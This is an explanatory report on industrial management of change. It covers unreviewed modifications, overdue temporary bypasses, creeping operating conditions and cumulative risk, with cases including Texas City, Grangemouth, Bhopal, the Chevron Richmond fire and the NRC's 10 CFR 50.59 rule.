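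The supervisor knew the situation was abnormal, so he kept the number of people to a minimum and ordered breathing apparatus for the workers unbolting the drum. These precautions dealt with toxic fumes but not with hot vapour that could ignite. In *Management of Change*, Hansen and Gammel (2008), two American industrial safety managers, argue that a review by people with experience in operations, safety and engineering calculations could have prevented the deaths. Two years before the deaths, an investigation team had recommended written procedures for cooling and emptying partly filled drums. The other case in the *CSB Safety Bulletin* was an October 1998 explosion in a reaction vessel at a detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore, which injured four people.

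Hansen and Gammel point out that workers cannot recognise a deviation that needs review unless their procedures define the limits of normal operation. This makes the bulletin's advice hard to follow in unusual situations, because often nobody has written limits for them.

### Deterioration without a decision

Corrosion, wear and fatigue don't obviously prompt anyone to request a review, but a company usually has to decide at some point whether to keep using the damaged equipment. The Texas City refinery faced this decision during maintenance in 2003, after corrosion had caused some of the blowdown drum's baffles to fall. These internal plates helped to separate liquid from vapour. Inspectors could not examine the inside of the drum because more baffles might fall. The refinery returned the drum to service without an MOC review of whether it could still work as intended. The water supply for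 cooling hot discharges had also been out of use for about two years without a review.

The June 2000 refinery fire described earlier, at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland, shows how damage can build slowly after old modifications. HSE's *BP Grangemouth* (2003) found that the hidden tee joining the branch pipe was a "set-on" tee, although the design specified a forged fitting. Removing the nearby valve left the rest of the branch, with two more valves on it, hanging from the weld. Modelling showed that movement of the pipework overstressed the tee once the valve was gone. An engineer checking the removal against the drawings would have assumed that the branch had the forged fitting.

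Only seven of the 19 start-up attempts before the fire reached the section containing the tee, but vibration had occurred there occasionally over the previous two years. In March 1999 the vibration broke the connection to a flow instrument on the same transfer line, and workers repaired it without finding the source of the vibration. In May 2000 an operator twice saw the line shake violently, but the engineers responsible for the pipework did not hear about it.

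On 10 June the branch broke off upstream of the first isolation valve, so nobody could stop the contents of the column from escaping. The government's laboratory found fatigue cracks in the weld but could not tell whether they had grown slowly during normal operation or quickly during the repeated start-ups. The start-ups probably contributed, but how much is uncertain.

HSE concluded that the safety report's claim of adequate controls was partly unjustified when BP wrote it and plainly wrong by June 2000, when all these problems were present at once. BP had not used the report to check whether the unit still operated as described. HSE recommended regular reviews that would compare each unit's operating history, inspections and modifications with its earlier risk assessments. IChemE also concluded that MOC reviews should allow for the abnormal conditions that unreliable equipment creates.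 A reviewer who assumed steady running at Grangemouth would have underestimated the stress on the pipe.

### Work before approval

Sometimes everyone agrees that a change needs review, but the work goes ahead first. Hansen and Gammel describe this as a common weakness in emergency changes. Companies reasonably allow a quicker procedure when equipment fails at night, but they often skip the full review afterwards. By then the plant is running, and a reviewer who objects has to argue for shutting it down. At Texas City, auditors reported in 2001 that several operating units had made changes without starting an MOC review. In 2004 they found that staff were still making changes before getting the forms signed and the required actions completed.

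The trailers were an example. Goff and Holroyd note that for 30 years contractors had used trailers in that area during maintenance shutdowns, and nobody had questioned putting people so close to hazardous equipment. The location was convenient, and in 2002 the refinery installed permanent utility connections there. The CSB found that the trailers stood as little as 121 feet (37 metres) from the blowdown drum.

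On 27 September 2004, staff completed an MOC form for one double-wide trailer. The review team discussed what could go wrong and correctly noted on a checklist that the trailer would be within 350 feet of two process units. They therefore had to analyse the danger to the building, using a workbook that Amoco had developed, but nobody on the team had learned how to use it. They instead attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout and measured how far it would be from a catalyst warehouse. Contractors moved in that November, which violated the refinery's policy because two required actions were unfinished and the unit's superintendent had not approved the change.

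In January and February 2005, the refinery put nine more trailers in the same area without any MOC review. Twelve of the 20 people in the double-wide trailer died in the explosion, and three died in another trailer.

A complete review might still have allowed the trailers. Putting one closer than 350 feet required an analysis but was not prohibited. The CSB found that the workbook underestimated how badly an explosion could injure people in trailers. The method also averaged occupancy over a year, which made a trailer that was full for a few months seem less dangerous. BP later introduced exclusion zones around areas where explosions were possible. Some companies went further, including the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, which the CSB reports moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and from 2013 required blast-resistant ones for maintenance shutdowns.

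### One project in several pieces

The Amoco workbook told users to assess a cluster of trailers as one building, because a single explosion could hit everyone in it. The refinery reviewed one trailer and ignored the other nine, so nobody considered the total number of people at risk. The CSB attributed the failures mainly to poor training, unclear responsibilities for maintenance shutdowns and a lack of checks on MOC reviews. The result was the same as if staff had deliberately divided up the project to avoid scrutiny.

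A threshold for a fuller review can encourage people to split projects to stay below it. Suppose a company requires a full HAZOP for any change that raises output by more than 10%, and only a short checklist for smaller increases. A production manager who wants about 19% more output could avoid the HAZOP by proposing a larger pump impeller, a larger control valve and a hotter furnace in successive quarters, each raising output by 6% (1.06³ ≈ 1.19).

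The manager may have an innocent reason for splitting the project, such as a budget that pays for only one item at a time. Either way, the manager knows the full scope from the start, whereas nobody plans creeping changes together. Reviewers could therefore use the change form to ask what else the project includes, and apply the threshold to the whole project. A manager could still answer dishonestly, but could no longer claim that nobody had asked.

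### What accident databases can show

The available databases do not clearly show how often accidents follow changes, or whether the usual problem is a missing review or a poor one. ARIA's *Small Or Big Changes, Not Managing Them Can Be Risky!* (2019), from France's industrial accident database, refers to "many examples" of accidents involving changes. Hansen and Gammel report that numerous investigations have found weaknesses in MOC. Neither description includes a percentage.

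eMARS, the European Union's database of major accidents, also shows how broad categories can hide the role of MOC. HIAD's *Explosion catalytic cracking unit refinery* (2020), a record in a database of hydrogen accidents, draws on an eMARS entry about a refinery explosion. Recent modifications had probably prevented gas from venting properly. Staff had also reused a procedure from an earlier maintenance job, although the reactor now contained much more unregenerated catalyst. eMARS gave the causes as plant or equipment, human and organisational. Someone counting accidents by these categories could not tell whether the company had reviewed the modifications badly or not at all.

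Even a more detailed database would need clear rules for counting, because a single accident can fit more than one category. The Texas City explosion involved some changes that were not reviewed and others whose review was faulty.

| Change at Texas City | MOC review | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower stack, 1997 | None | The refinery called it a replacement in kind |
| Extra unit for the control-room operator, 2001 | Carried out | BP recorded a drill programme that auditors could not find |
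| Collapsed baffles, 2003 | None | The refinery put the drum back into service |
| First trailer, 2004 | Incomplete | The team did not analyse the danger from an explosion |
| Nine more trailers, 2005 | None | Nobody added up the people at risk |
| Altered start-up steps | None | Managers accepted them as normal practice |

If a database allowed only one entry for each accident, an analyst could reasonably put Texas City under either "no review" or "poor review". The CSB could draw up a detailed list because it spent two years on the case. Investigators with less time may not look for old modifications at all.

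Even a reliable figure for the percentage of accidents that followed reviewed changes would not show how well management of change (MOC) works. Suppose that a group of plants makes 1,000 changes and reviews 950 of them, and that ten of the changes later cause accidents, five reviewed and five unreviewed. Half of the accidents followed reviewed changes, but the unreviewed changes were 19 times as likely to cause one (5 in 50, or 10%, compared with 5 in 950, or about 0.5%). These rates cannot be calculated from accident databases, which do not count the changes that caused no harm.

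Even these rates would not prove that the reviews prevented accidents. People may skip reviews when they are in a hurry, and hurried work may be more dangerous for other reasons. They may also skip reviews of trivial changes, which would make skipping review look safer than it is. And when a review leads a company to abandon or redesign a dangerous proposal, there is no accident to record.

Enforcement figures have similar limits, since inspectors see only some sites and companies can contest the findings. In 1992 OSHA cited the Texas City refinery because relief valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place. It suggested a closed system with a flare as one remedy. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a 1994 settlement without a follow-up inspection. A count of upheld violations would therefore have left out this citation, even though it concerned the kind of equipment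 that released the vapour in 2005.

A company can estimate more directly how many changes escape review at its own site by sampling differences between the plant and its older drawings, then checking how many have an MOC file. Auditors would probably have found the narrower stack at Texas City this way. To find the altered start-up steps, they would also have needed to compare the written procedure with the control-room records.

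## Why do temporary changes and disabled safeguards stay in place?

A properly reviewed temporary change can still leave a plant running in an unreviewed state if the change stays in place after its approval expires. Reviewers may accept a weakness for a few weeks that they would refuse to accept permanently, and their reasoning no longer applies once the end date passes.

### How a temporary change should end

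Suppose a pipe carrying hot solvent starts to leak in March, and the company wants to fit a clamp around it until the plant shuts down for maintenance in October. The change request should give October as the end date, and the engineers should assess the clamp for that period. They should also specify compensating measures to make up for lost protection while the change lasts, such as lowering the pressure and inspecting the clamp every week. One named person has to make sure the new pipe arrives and the job is on the shutdown list. In October the crew replaces the pipe and removes the clamp. If the company wants to keep the clamp instead, it needs to review the clamp as a permanent modification and check whether the pipe underneath is still thinning.

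A bypass deliberately disables a safeguard while the process keeps running. It needs tighter control because the protection disappears at once. There are good reasons to use one, such as testing a trip on a running plant, which technicians often cannot do unless they prevent the trip from shutting the plant down. They may turn a key switch, or "force" a signal by fixing it at a normal value in the control software. The plant looks the same afterwards, so a written log is essential. Each new shift should read the log, which should record which safeguard is disabled and why, who gave permission, and when the bypass must end.

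The international standard IEC 61511 covers the sensors, logic and valves that make up automatic trips. Clause 16.2.3, which the equipment maker Schneider Electric quotes, requires compensating measures during a bypass, along with limits on how long the bypass lasts and on process conditions. Operators must know the time limit and what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it. The next clause allows the process to continue running only if a hazard analysis has found the compensating measures adequate. According to the trade website InstrumentationTools, these measures replace the disabled function with either redundant equipment or administrative controls.

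The consultancy Kenexis advises companies to base the maximum bypass time on the repair time or test interval already assumed in the trip's reliability calculation. In the pressure vessel example, the trip's average probability of failure is 0.01 when technicians test it every year. If they also bypass it for 1% of the year, or less than four days, with nothing in its place, the average rises to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.02. Testing the trip every two years instead of every year would raise the average by about the same amount.

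### Why the end date passes

Many repairs require a shutdown, which reduces output immediately, while the benefit of restoring a safeguard is invisible unless something goes wrong. Waiting can be the right choice, because shutting down and restarting can also be dangerous, as Texas City showed. But if a planned shutdown is postponed or a spare part arrives late, the temporary measure has to be extended.

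Operators can usually extend a temporary change with a signature, but they need parts, people and time on the plant to remove it. Goff and colleagues heard from offshore workers that operators sometimes used risk assessments instead of repairing equipment, either because it was obsolete or to manage a maintenance backlog. Some assessments stayed open for lack of spare parts or skilled people, and others because the problem no longer seemed urgent once a temporary fix was in place. Compensating measures can therefore reduce the pressure to restore the safeguards they replace.

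The person responsible may also leave before the work is finished. In trials of the workshop method for finding creeping changes, Goff and Holroyd learned of a study that had stalled because the employee doing it had moved to another post. Without a new owner, an expired change can stay in a register without anyone acting on it. The trials also showed that a company needed to develop rules for overriding trips.

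A plant may run for a year without incident only because no upset occurred that needed the missing safeguard, but people can take that year as proof that the change is safe. Even Flixborough's bypass pipe was in use for two months before it failed.

### A few more hours

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins discusses the decision to keep running with a failed safety system in *Failure to Learn* (2009), his book on Texas City. According to Goff and colleagues, he argues that a few more hours add only a little risk, but it is hard to know how long the degraded state will last. The longer it lasts, the more likely people are to accept the higher risk as normal.

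With the trip disconnected, the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. The chance of a burst during one eight-hour shift is only about one in a million, so a supervisor can reasonably decide to wait until morning. The chance during a week is about 1 in 50,000. If managers extend the bypass week by week, the risk from each extension looks equally small, but after about five weeks the total risk reaches the company's annual allowance of 1 in 10,000. After a year, the total is ten times the allowance.

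Hopkins's argument implies that before managers consider how long a repair will take, they should decide the total time they can accept without the safeguard. At each extension, they should count the hours already used. Otherwise they will judge each extension from the last approval, even though the condition of the plant has not changed since the first day. The argument does not require a company to shut down whenever a safeguard fails.

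### Operational risk assessments offshore

Offshore companies often make these decisions through an operational risk assessment (ORA), which compares the risk of running with a degraded safeguard to the normal risk. The trade association OEUK, formerly OGUK, publishes guidance on ORAs.

*Operational Risk Assessment* (2025), which Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, adapted from an earlier edition of the British guidance, sets out the procedure in detail. When a safeguard no longer meets its performance standard, the installation manager first decides whether to stop the affected operation. A team then works out which major accidents the safeguard helps to prevent or limit, how severe and likely they are without it, and which other safeguards depend on it. A low likelihood alone does not justify continuing without effective compensating measures.

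The team first considers shutting down the equipment, then an engineered substitute, then procedural restrictions such as a ban on welding nearby, and, as a last resort, relying on a person to do the safeguard's job. It then reassesses the risk with these measures in place and recommends either continuing or shutting down. NOPSEMA warns against using an ORA to justify a decision managers have already made. It advises companies to plan for foreseeable failures in advance, when there is less production pressure.

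Each ORA needs a validity period, during which the company must restore the safeguard. NOPSEMA generally discourages "re-setting the clock" by renewing the assessment and moving the repair date. It also says that companies should not use ORAs for permanent or long-term impairment, and should normally treat such impairment as a modification that requires a revised safety case. A safety case is the document in which an operator shows that it controls its major hazards.

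British companies have often had trouble keeping ORAs temporary. According to Goff and Holroyd, HSE inspections of ageing platforms found that ORAs could stay in place for long periods, and that having several on the same equipment made the consequences harder to assess. *Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea* (Jamieson and Yasinskiy, 2023) analysed 147 HSE inspection letters to 56 companies and counted 1,062 compliance failures of all kinds. Recurring problems included degraded safeguards with no ORA and compensating measures that nobody had put in place.

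They also found that companies had based some validity periods on the time needed for the repair instead of the risk. If a part takes nine months to arrive, such an ORA lasts nine months, whether or not the platform can safely wait that long. Kenexis's advice on trips is different because the reliability calculation assumes a repair time that the trip has to meet, so engineers should redo the calculation if delivery will take longer.

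These findings do not establish a reliable industry-wide rate of overdue ORAs, temporary changes or bypasses. Goff and Holroyd do not say how many ORAs were open or for how long, and Jamieson and Yasinskiy counted failures in letters from inspectors, who look for problems.

Even a count at one site could mislead. Suppose a plant makes 100 bypasses a year and removes 90 of them after one day, but leaves the other ten in place for six months each. On an average day, about five bypasses would be open, about 95% of them long ones. An inspector visiting that day might think the plant rarely removed its bypasses on time, although it had done so nine times out of ten. The long ones would still account for most of the lost protection. A company therefore needs to measure both the share of bypasses that overrun and the total time each safeguard is unavailable.

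### What the cumulative risk guidelines add up

After these problems became apparent, the British industry wrote guidance on assessing open faults together. OEUK's *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* use "deviation" for any equipment, procedure or person that cannot function as effectively as intended. This covers degraded safety equipment, maintenance backlogs and poorly planned changes. Companies should already be managing each deviation on its own, for instance through an ORA. They must then consider how the deviations interact and whether the remaining measures can control the total risk.

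*Managing cumulative risk*, the launch notice from Aberdeen's chamber of commerce (AGCC), says that the guidelines include worked examples and several possible methods. OEUK explains that different problems may need different methods. Counting open ORAs is not enough, although NOPSEMA suggests tracking that number as an indicator of the plant's condition. The invented platform below, for example, has only four deviations, but their compensating measures conflict.

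| Open deviation | Reason for accepting it temporarily |
|---|---|
| A gas detector is faulty | An operator patrols the area with a portable detector |
| An emergency valve closes too slowly | The same operator can close another valve by hand |
| Fire pump A is awaiting parts | Fire pump B can supply enough water |
| Fire pump B is overdue for testing | Fire pump A is available as a backup |

The last two reasons cannot both be valid. Each may have been true when somebody wrote it, but the company should have reopened the assessment of pump B when pump A failed. The operator also cannot patrol one area and close a valve in another at the same time. NOPSEMA advises installation managers to check whether any existing ORA relies on a newly degraded safeguard. It also wants offshore and onshore managers to have an overview of all open ORAs, which could be grouped by safeguard or area.

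An overview can also help managers decide what to repair first. In the pressure vessel example, a busy operator and a disconnected trip would together raise the accident frequency to 2 in 1,000 a year. Reducing the operator's workload would only halve it, while reconnecting the trip would cut it by 99%. OEUK recommends using the assessment to identify the repairs that would reduce risk most.

The guidelines depend on the company knowing its deviations. The Energy Institute describes its creeping change workshop as complementary because it can find deviations missing from the list. Australian law also requires an operator to revise its safety case after a series of risk increases that are significant in total, even if no single increase is, according to NOPSEMA.

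Guidance has not solved the problem in Britain. After inspecting 13 North Sea operators between 2022 and 2024, HSE (2025) reported that cumulative risk remained a challenge and that the industry was willing to accept more degradation of its safeguards instead of repairing them. This suggests that some companies know about the faults and tolerate them. If so, a better list of faults will not be enough to get them repaired.

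### Bhopal's safeguards

The world's deadliest industrial accident happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal where several safeguards were out of action at once. Union Carbide India Limited (UCIL), which was 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide, ran the plant. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The liquid boiled, the relief valve opened and the vapour spread over the city. The state government later put the deaths at 3,787, and other estimates are several times higher.

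| Safeguard | Condition that night | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration, to keep the MIC near 0°C | Shut down | June 1984 |
| High-temperature alarm | Of no use, because the uncooled tank was normally warmer than the alarm setting of about 11°C | After the refrigeration stopped |
| Scrubber, to neutralise vapour with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for a runaway reaction | Late October, by most accounts |
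| Flare, to burn vapour | Disconnected while a corroded pipe awaited replacement, and also too small | Accounts range from weeks to months |
| Water sprays | Able to reach only about half the height of the escaping gas | A limit of the original equipment |
| Spare tank, for emergency transfers | Not empty, and not used | Uncertain |

Local managers shut down the refrigeration, according to most accounts to save money. The scrubber went on standby when the plant stopped producing MIC in October. Both safeguards were still needed, because the hazard came from the stored liquid and the tank was still full, but standby may have seemed reasonable for a unit that was not running.

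Responsibility for the plant's condition is disputed. Union Carbide said UCIL ran daily operations, and its chairman, Warren Anderson, said in 1985 that the plant should not have been operating in that state. Critics blame the parent company for the plant's design and for pressure to cut costs. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former UCIL managers and executives of causing death by negligence.

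How the water got in is also disputed. One explanation is that workers were washing nearby pipes without inserting a metal plate to isolate them, and the water passed through leaking valves and a connecting pipe that the plant had added earlier that year. Union Carbide blames sabotage. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant for the company, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled employee had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose. He cited the missing gauge and signs that staff had altered records, and said that water from the washing could not have reached the tank. Critics reply that the evidence is circumstantial and comes from a company with a strong interest in the answer. No court has convicted anyone of sabotage.

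Sabotage would explain how the water got into the tank, but not the condition of the safeguards. Union Carbide also maintains that the safeguards could not have contained such a large reaction even in working order. This is plausible for the scrubber and the flare, which were too small, but less convincing for the refrigeration. Cold MIC reacts more slowly with water, and the temperature alarm would have been useful if the tank had been kept near 0°C. A slower reaction and a working alarm could have given the operators more time to respond.

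## How do operating conditions creep beyond what a plant was designed for?

A plant can lose protection even when every safeguard is in service if its operators gradually run it harder or hotter, or feed it different raw materials. Whether anyone notices depends on which limits the company has written down and what each one is meant to prevent.

### From design basis to operating limits

Designers estimate the normal operating conditions and how far an upset could push them. They choose a design pressure and a design temperature beyond that range, and make the equipment strong enough to withstand both at once, because steel weakens as it gets hotter. They then add a corrosion allowance, extra metal that can corrode away over the equipment's life without leaving the wall too thin.

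Suppose a steel pipe carries oil at 330°C. Its design temperature is 400°C, and the company sets a safe operating limit of 380°C so that operators have time to respond. The designers expect corrosion to remove 0.1 mm a year, so they add 3 mm of metal, enough for 30 years. If the company later runs the pipe at 360°C, the temperature is still within both limits, but if the extra heat triples the corrosion rate, the added metal will last only ten years.

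Safe operating limits often guard against failures that could happen within minutes or hours. In 2014 the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry, published Recommended Practice 584 to deal with slower damage. The document describes "integrity operating windows", the ranges of temperature, composition and other conditions within which equipment should deteriorate no faster than inspectors expect. For this pipe, the upper temperature limit might be 340°C.

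API 584 sorts the limits by urgency. Operators must act at once if the process crosses a critical limit, and within a set time if it crosses a standard one. Specialists use informational limits to follow long-term trends. A day at 345°C would do the pipe little harm, but after a year at that temperature the inspectors should recalculate how long the pipe will last.

### Successive increases in throughput

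Higher throughput affects several pieces of equipment at once, each with a different margin. For example, the owner of a hypothetical unit designed for 100 tonnes an hour might raise its throughput by 5% four times.

The unit's pump supplies 6 bar to push liquid through the pipework and a control valve. Friction in the pipework takes up 4 bar at first, and this loss rises with the square of the flow, leaving less pressure for the valve. (A real pump would also deliver less pressure at higher flow.) The heat exchanger can cool 112 tonnes an hour just before its annual cleaning, when it is dirtiest. The relief valve can discharge 120 tonnes an hour and must take the whole feed if something blocks the outlet. The flare can burn 500 tonnes an hour, and a power failure would send it 420 tonnes an hour from this unit and its neighbours. The table assumes that the neighbours grow at the same rate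 as this unit.

| Throughput (tonnes an hour) | Pressure left for the control valve (bar) | Spare cooling before cleaning (tonnes an hour) | Spare relief capacity (tonnes an hour) | Spare flare capacity (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| 105 | 1.6 | 7 | 15 | 59 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 37 |
| 116 | 0.6 | −4 | 4 | 14 |
| 122 | 0.1 | −10 | −2 | −11 |

The exchanger is the first to lack capacity, after the third increase, and at that stage only when it is dirty. The liquid then leaves hotter than the designers intended and may corrode the next pipe faster, perhaps without setting off an alarm. The relief valve and the flare lack capacity after the fourth increase, but nobody would notice this during normal operation.

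Operators would notice the problem with the pump, because the control valve would be almost fully open and could no longer regulate the flow well. A larger pump would fix this, but installing one without checking the rest of the unit would remove the most visible sign of trouble and make a fifth increase possible.

### The Chevron Richmond fire

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Hot oil escaped and formed a vapour cloud around 19 employees, who all got out before or just after it caught fire. Six people had minor injuries, and about 15,000 local residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

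CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) attributes the pipe failure to sulfidation, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil react with steel and thin it. The pipe carried light gas oil from the crude unit's distillation column. The designers could use carbon steel, which resists sulfidation poorly, because other equipment removed hydrogen sulphide, the most corrosive of these compounds, from the oil. In 1991 the refinery took that equipment out of service without a management-of-change review of the effect on corrosion.

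The crude oil was changing too. In 1984 about 85% of it came from Alaska's North Slope and contained about 1% sulphur. As the refinery bought more foreign crude, the sulphur content of its supply rose, by 32% between 1998 and 1999 alone, and by 2012 it was nearly 85% higher than in 1984. The gas oil also left the column hotter, at 680°F (360°C) in 2002 compared with 625°F (329°C) in 1992, and higher temperatures speed up sulfidation.

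The refinery kept total sulphur in the blended crude below the limit in the unit's design basis. Chevron carried out an MOC review whenever it introduced a new crude, but these reviews covered general operating issues and left out sulfidation. Nobody reviewed how the overall rise in sulphur affected corrosion or changed the inspection programme to allow for it. The CSB concluded that this failed to meet the industry's piping inspection code, which calls for MOC to cover process changes and involve corrosion experts. California's workplace safety regulator issued 25 citations after the fire, but none for failing to review the rise in sulphur.

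The CSB's figures for the section of pipe that burst show how much faster it corroded in its last ten years:

| Year | Approximate wall thickness | Average loss since the previous measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 0.322 inches (8.2 mm) | |
| 2002 | 0.216 inches (5.5 mm) | 0.004 inches a year |
| 2012 | 0.032 inches (0.8 mm) | 0.018 inches a year |

Inspectors estimate how long a pipe will last from its spare thickness and its corrosion rate:

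remaining life = (present thickness − minimum thickness) / corrosion rate

API's default minimum thickness for a pipe of this diameter was 0.11 inches, although a pipe this hot probably needed more. At the average corrosion rate from 1976 to 2002, the section would have thinned to that minimum in 2028, 26 years later. At the average rate from 2002 to 2012, it would have done so around 2008, in less than six years. The calculation is rough because corrosion had probably begun to speed up before 2002.

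The steel in this section was also unusually vulnerable to corrosion because it contained only 0.01% silicon. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel with more. The elbow next to it contained 0.16% and lost much less metal. After its own investigation, Chevron also blamed sulphur corrosion accelerated by low silicon, according to Richmond Confidential's *Chevron reports cause of August 6 refinery fire* (2013).

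The silicon content stayed the same throughout, so it explains why this section failed before its neighbours but not why corrosion accelerated. The rising sulphur and temperature help to explain the acceleration. How much each factor contributed is uncertain, and the fire could still be seen as a failure of materials and inspection, with the changing crude as a minor factor.

### A limit that did not track the damage

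By 2012 the line had 24 permanent points for measuring wall thickness, but none on the section that burst. An inspector measured that section in 2002, after a colleague noticed the higher operating temperature. He found accelerated corrosion and recommended replacing the section with a more resistant steel at the next shutdown. Management called his work "a save", but the refinery left the section in place during the shutdowns of 2007 and 2011.

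By 2011, measurements of the 8-inch pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery indicated that it would become thinner than 0.14 inches before the next major shutdown, in 2016. Engineers had to evaluate the pipe once it reached this alert thickness. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes how the refinery justified lowering the alert thickness to 0.1 inches by applying a minimum thickness of 0.036 inches, calculated for one small part of the line, to the whole length of 8-inch pipe. The refinery left the replacement until 2016. During the 2011 shutdown, it had to replace much of the adjoining 12-inch pipe, which carried the same oil and met the same steel specification, because sulfidation had made it too thin.

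Staying within a limit protects equipment only if the limit applies to the conditions that cause the damage. Chevron limited total sulphur in the blended crude, but corrosion in this pipe also depended on the hydrogen sulphide in one stream, that stream's temperature and the composition of the steel. An integrity operating window for the pipe could have limited the stream's temperature and sulphur content directly, and required a new inspection when either rose. Chevron gave a general warning in its corrosion manual that temperature and sulphur "can creep up over time and multiply corrosion rates". A better limit might not have been enough, since managers had known for ten years that the pipe was thinning.

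Chevron had seen a similar failure at its Salt Lake City refinery in 2002. The temperature of one line had risen by more than 170°F (94°C) over the unit's life, and for the last two years it was too high for the instrument to measure. Chevron had monitored the line for 30 years, following industry standards. But the part that failed had corroded five times as fast as the places where inspectors took measurements. After the Richmond fire, Chevron checked the equivalent pipe at El Segundo, a near duplicate of the Richmond refinery. CSB reported that the pipe's wall had thinned from 0.322 inches to 0.12 inches at its thinnest point.

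### Millstone and the nuclear rule on changes

American nuclear plants have a more formal link between changes and the design basis. A plant's owner submits a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures, and the calculated consequences of a set of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on this report when it licenses the plant. A regulation from 1962, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which later changes the owner may make without the NRC's prior approval.

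The older version of the rule required approval for a change that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident described in the report, might create a new type of accident, or reduced certain safety margins. *NEI 96-07, Revision 1* (2000), an industry guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, recounts that companies and the NRC had interpreted these requirements differently, and that the differences became clear in 1996.

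In 1996 the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut became a national scandal. When refuelling Unit 1, its owner, Northeast Utilities, had routinely moved the entire reactor core into the spent-fuel pool, although the safety analysis treated moving about a third of the core as the normal case. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, so a full core puts a much greater load on the pool's cooling system. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, had pressed it for years to deal with the discrepancy, and *Time* magazine put his story on its cover that March.

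By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were shut down, and investigators were looking at problems well beyond the fuel pool. NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any reactor could restart. Unit 3 returned to service in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. In October 1996 NRC also asked other nuclear operators how they knew their plants matched their design bases.

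NRC had approved full-core removal at Unit 1 under set conditions, so the practice could be made acceptable. But for years the company had refuelled in a way its safety report did not support. A rule that compares proposed changes with the safety report gives little protection if the plant already departs from that report. NRC later cited what it had learned about how well plants conformed to their safety reports as a reason for revising the rule.

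### How minimal increases add up

The revised rule, published in NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), lets companies make changes that slightly increase risk without asking first. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires approval for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident covered by the safety report "(as updated)". Similar tests apply to equipment failures and to the radiation dose people would receive in an accident. A change that fails one of these tests may still be safe, but NRC has to review it first.

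Companies must keep the report up to date, which helps prevent the mistake in the control-valve example, where reviewers used an old relief calculation. But each change then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up.

For radiation doses, NRC dealt with this by making the permitted steps smaller as a plant gets closer to the limit. Without approval, a change may use up no more than 10% of the margin between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. In one of NRC's examples, an accident with fuel would give someone at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300 rem. The margin is 275 rem, so a change may add up to 27.5 rem. An increase from 25 to 65 rem would need approval, even though 65 is far below the limit.

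Without any other restriction, each full-sized change would leave 90% of the previous margin. After n changes, the remaining margin would be:

remaining margin = original margin × 0.9ⁿ

Seven changes would use up just over half the margin and 22 would use up about 90%, but the dose would never reach the limit. This is stricter than allowing every change to raise the dose by the same percentage, because those increases would grow with each change.

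For some accidents, NRC staff also have a lower guideline value, which is 75 rem for the fuel accident. A company starting at 25 rem could reach 75 rem in two steps, and any significant increase after that would need approval. NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted a clearer explanation of why the figure was 10% and how margins would be preserved if the test was used often. Some members thought the guideline values already limited the cumulative increase well enough. Their argument is good for accidents that have a guideline value, but for other accidents only the shrinking steps and the regulatory limit apply.

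Some companies wanted to be able to go up to the regulatory limit without approval. NRC refused because it wanted to check large increases in advance. Others objected that a company could be penalised for an earlier improvement. For example, if a plant reduced a calculated dose from 60 rem to 25 and later wanted to return to 60, it would need approval for the increase of 35, even though NRC had accepted 60 before. This is inconvenient for the company, but it stops managers from later using up the margin gained from a temporary improvement without review.

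Accident frequencies and equipment failures are harder to control in this way, because the NRC expected companies to judge them qualitatively. The NRC also accepted industry guidance that a change need not count as an increase if it is too small, or the analysis too uncertain, to show that the risk has risen. If reviewers cannot reliably detect a rise of less than 20%, ten changes that each raise the frequency of an accident by 5% could all pass unnoticed, although together they would raise it by 63%.

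The rule is stricter about the barriers that keep radioactive material in, such as the metal cladding around the fuel and the containment building. The NRC must approve any change that would cause a design limit for one of these barriers to be "exceeded or altered", even minimally. The rule also restricts changes to the calculation methods in the safety report, so companies cannot freely create margin by choosing a more favourable method.

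A comparable rule for refineries would probably have required an outside reviewer to check Chevron's lower alert thickness and the calculation behind it. It might have done little about the rising sulphur, because the refinery never exceeded or changed its sulphur limit. Before the rule could help there, someone would have had to recognise that the limit no longer protected the pipe.

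## Does the five-yearly hazard analysis catch accumulated changes?

American refineries and chemical plants must revalidate each process hazard analysis (PHA) at least every five years, which gives them a regular chance to ask whether an old limit still protects the equipment. A PHA covers a whole process, so the team can consider together the changes that MOC reviewers approved one at a time. What the team finds depends largely on how much of the old study it re-examines and whether anyone checks the records against the plant.

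### The five-year rules

Primatech's *Regulatory requirements and expectations for PHA revalidation*, a consultancy's guide, quotes OSHA's rule that a team must update and revalidate the process hazard analysis (PHA) every five years to assure that it "is consistent with the current process". At least one member must know the method of analysis, and at least one must have experience of that particular process. EPA's version, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, sets the same interval and accepts a revalidation done for OSHA. OSHA (2019) confirmed in reply to an enquiry that a long shutdown does not pause the five years.

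Companies must keep their earlier studies. OSHA first proposed that they keep only the two most recent, but decided that later teams would need the others. With the full series, a team can compare the plant with the first study as well as the last one, so the baseline doesn't shift with each new study.

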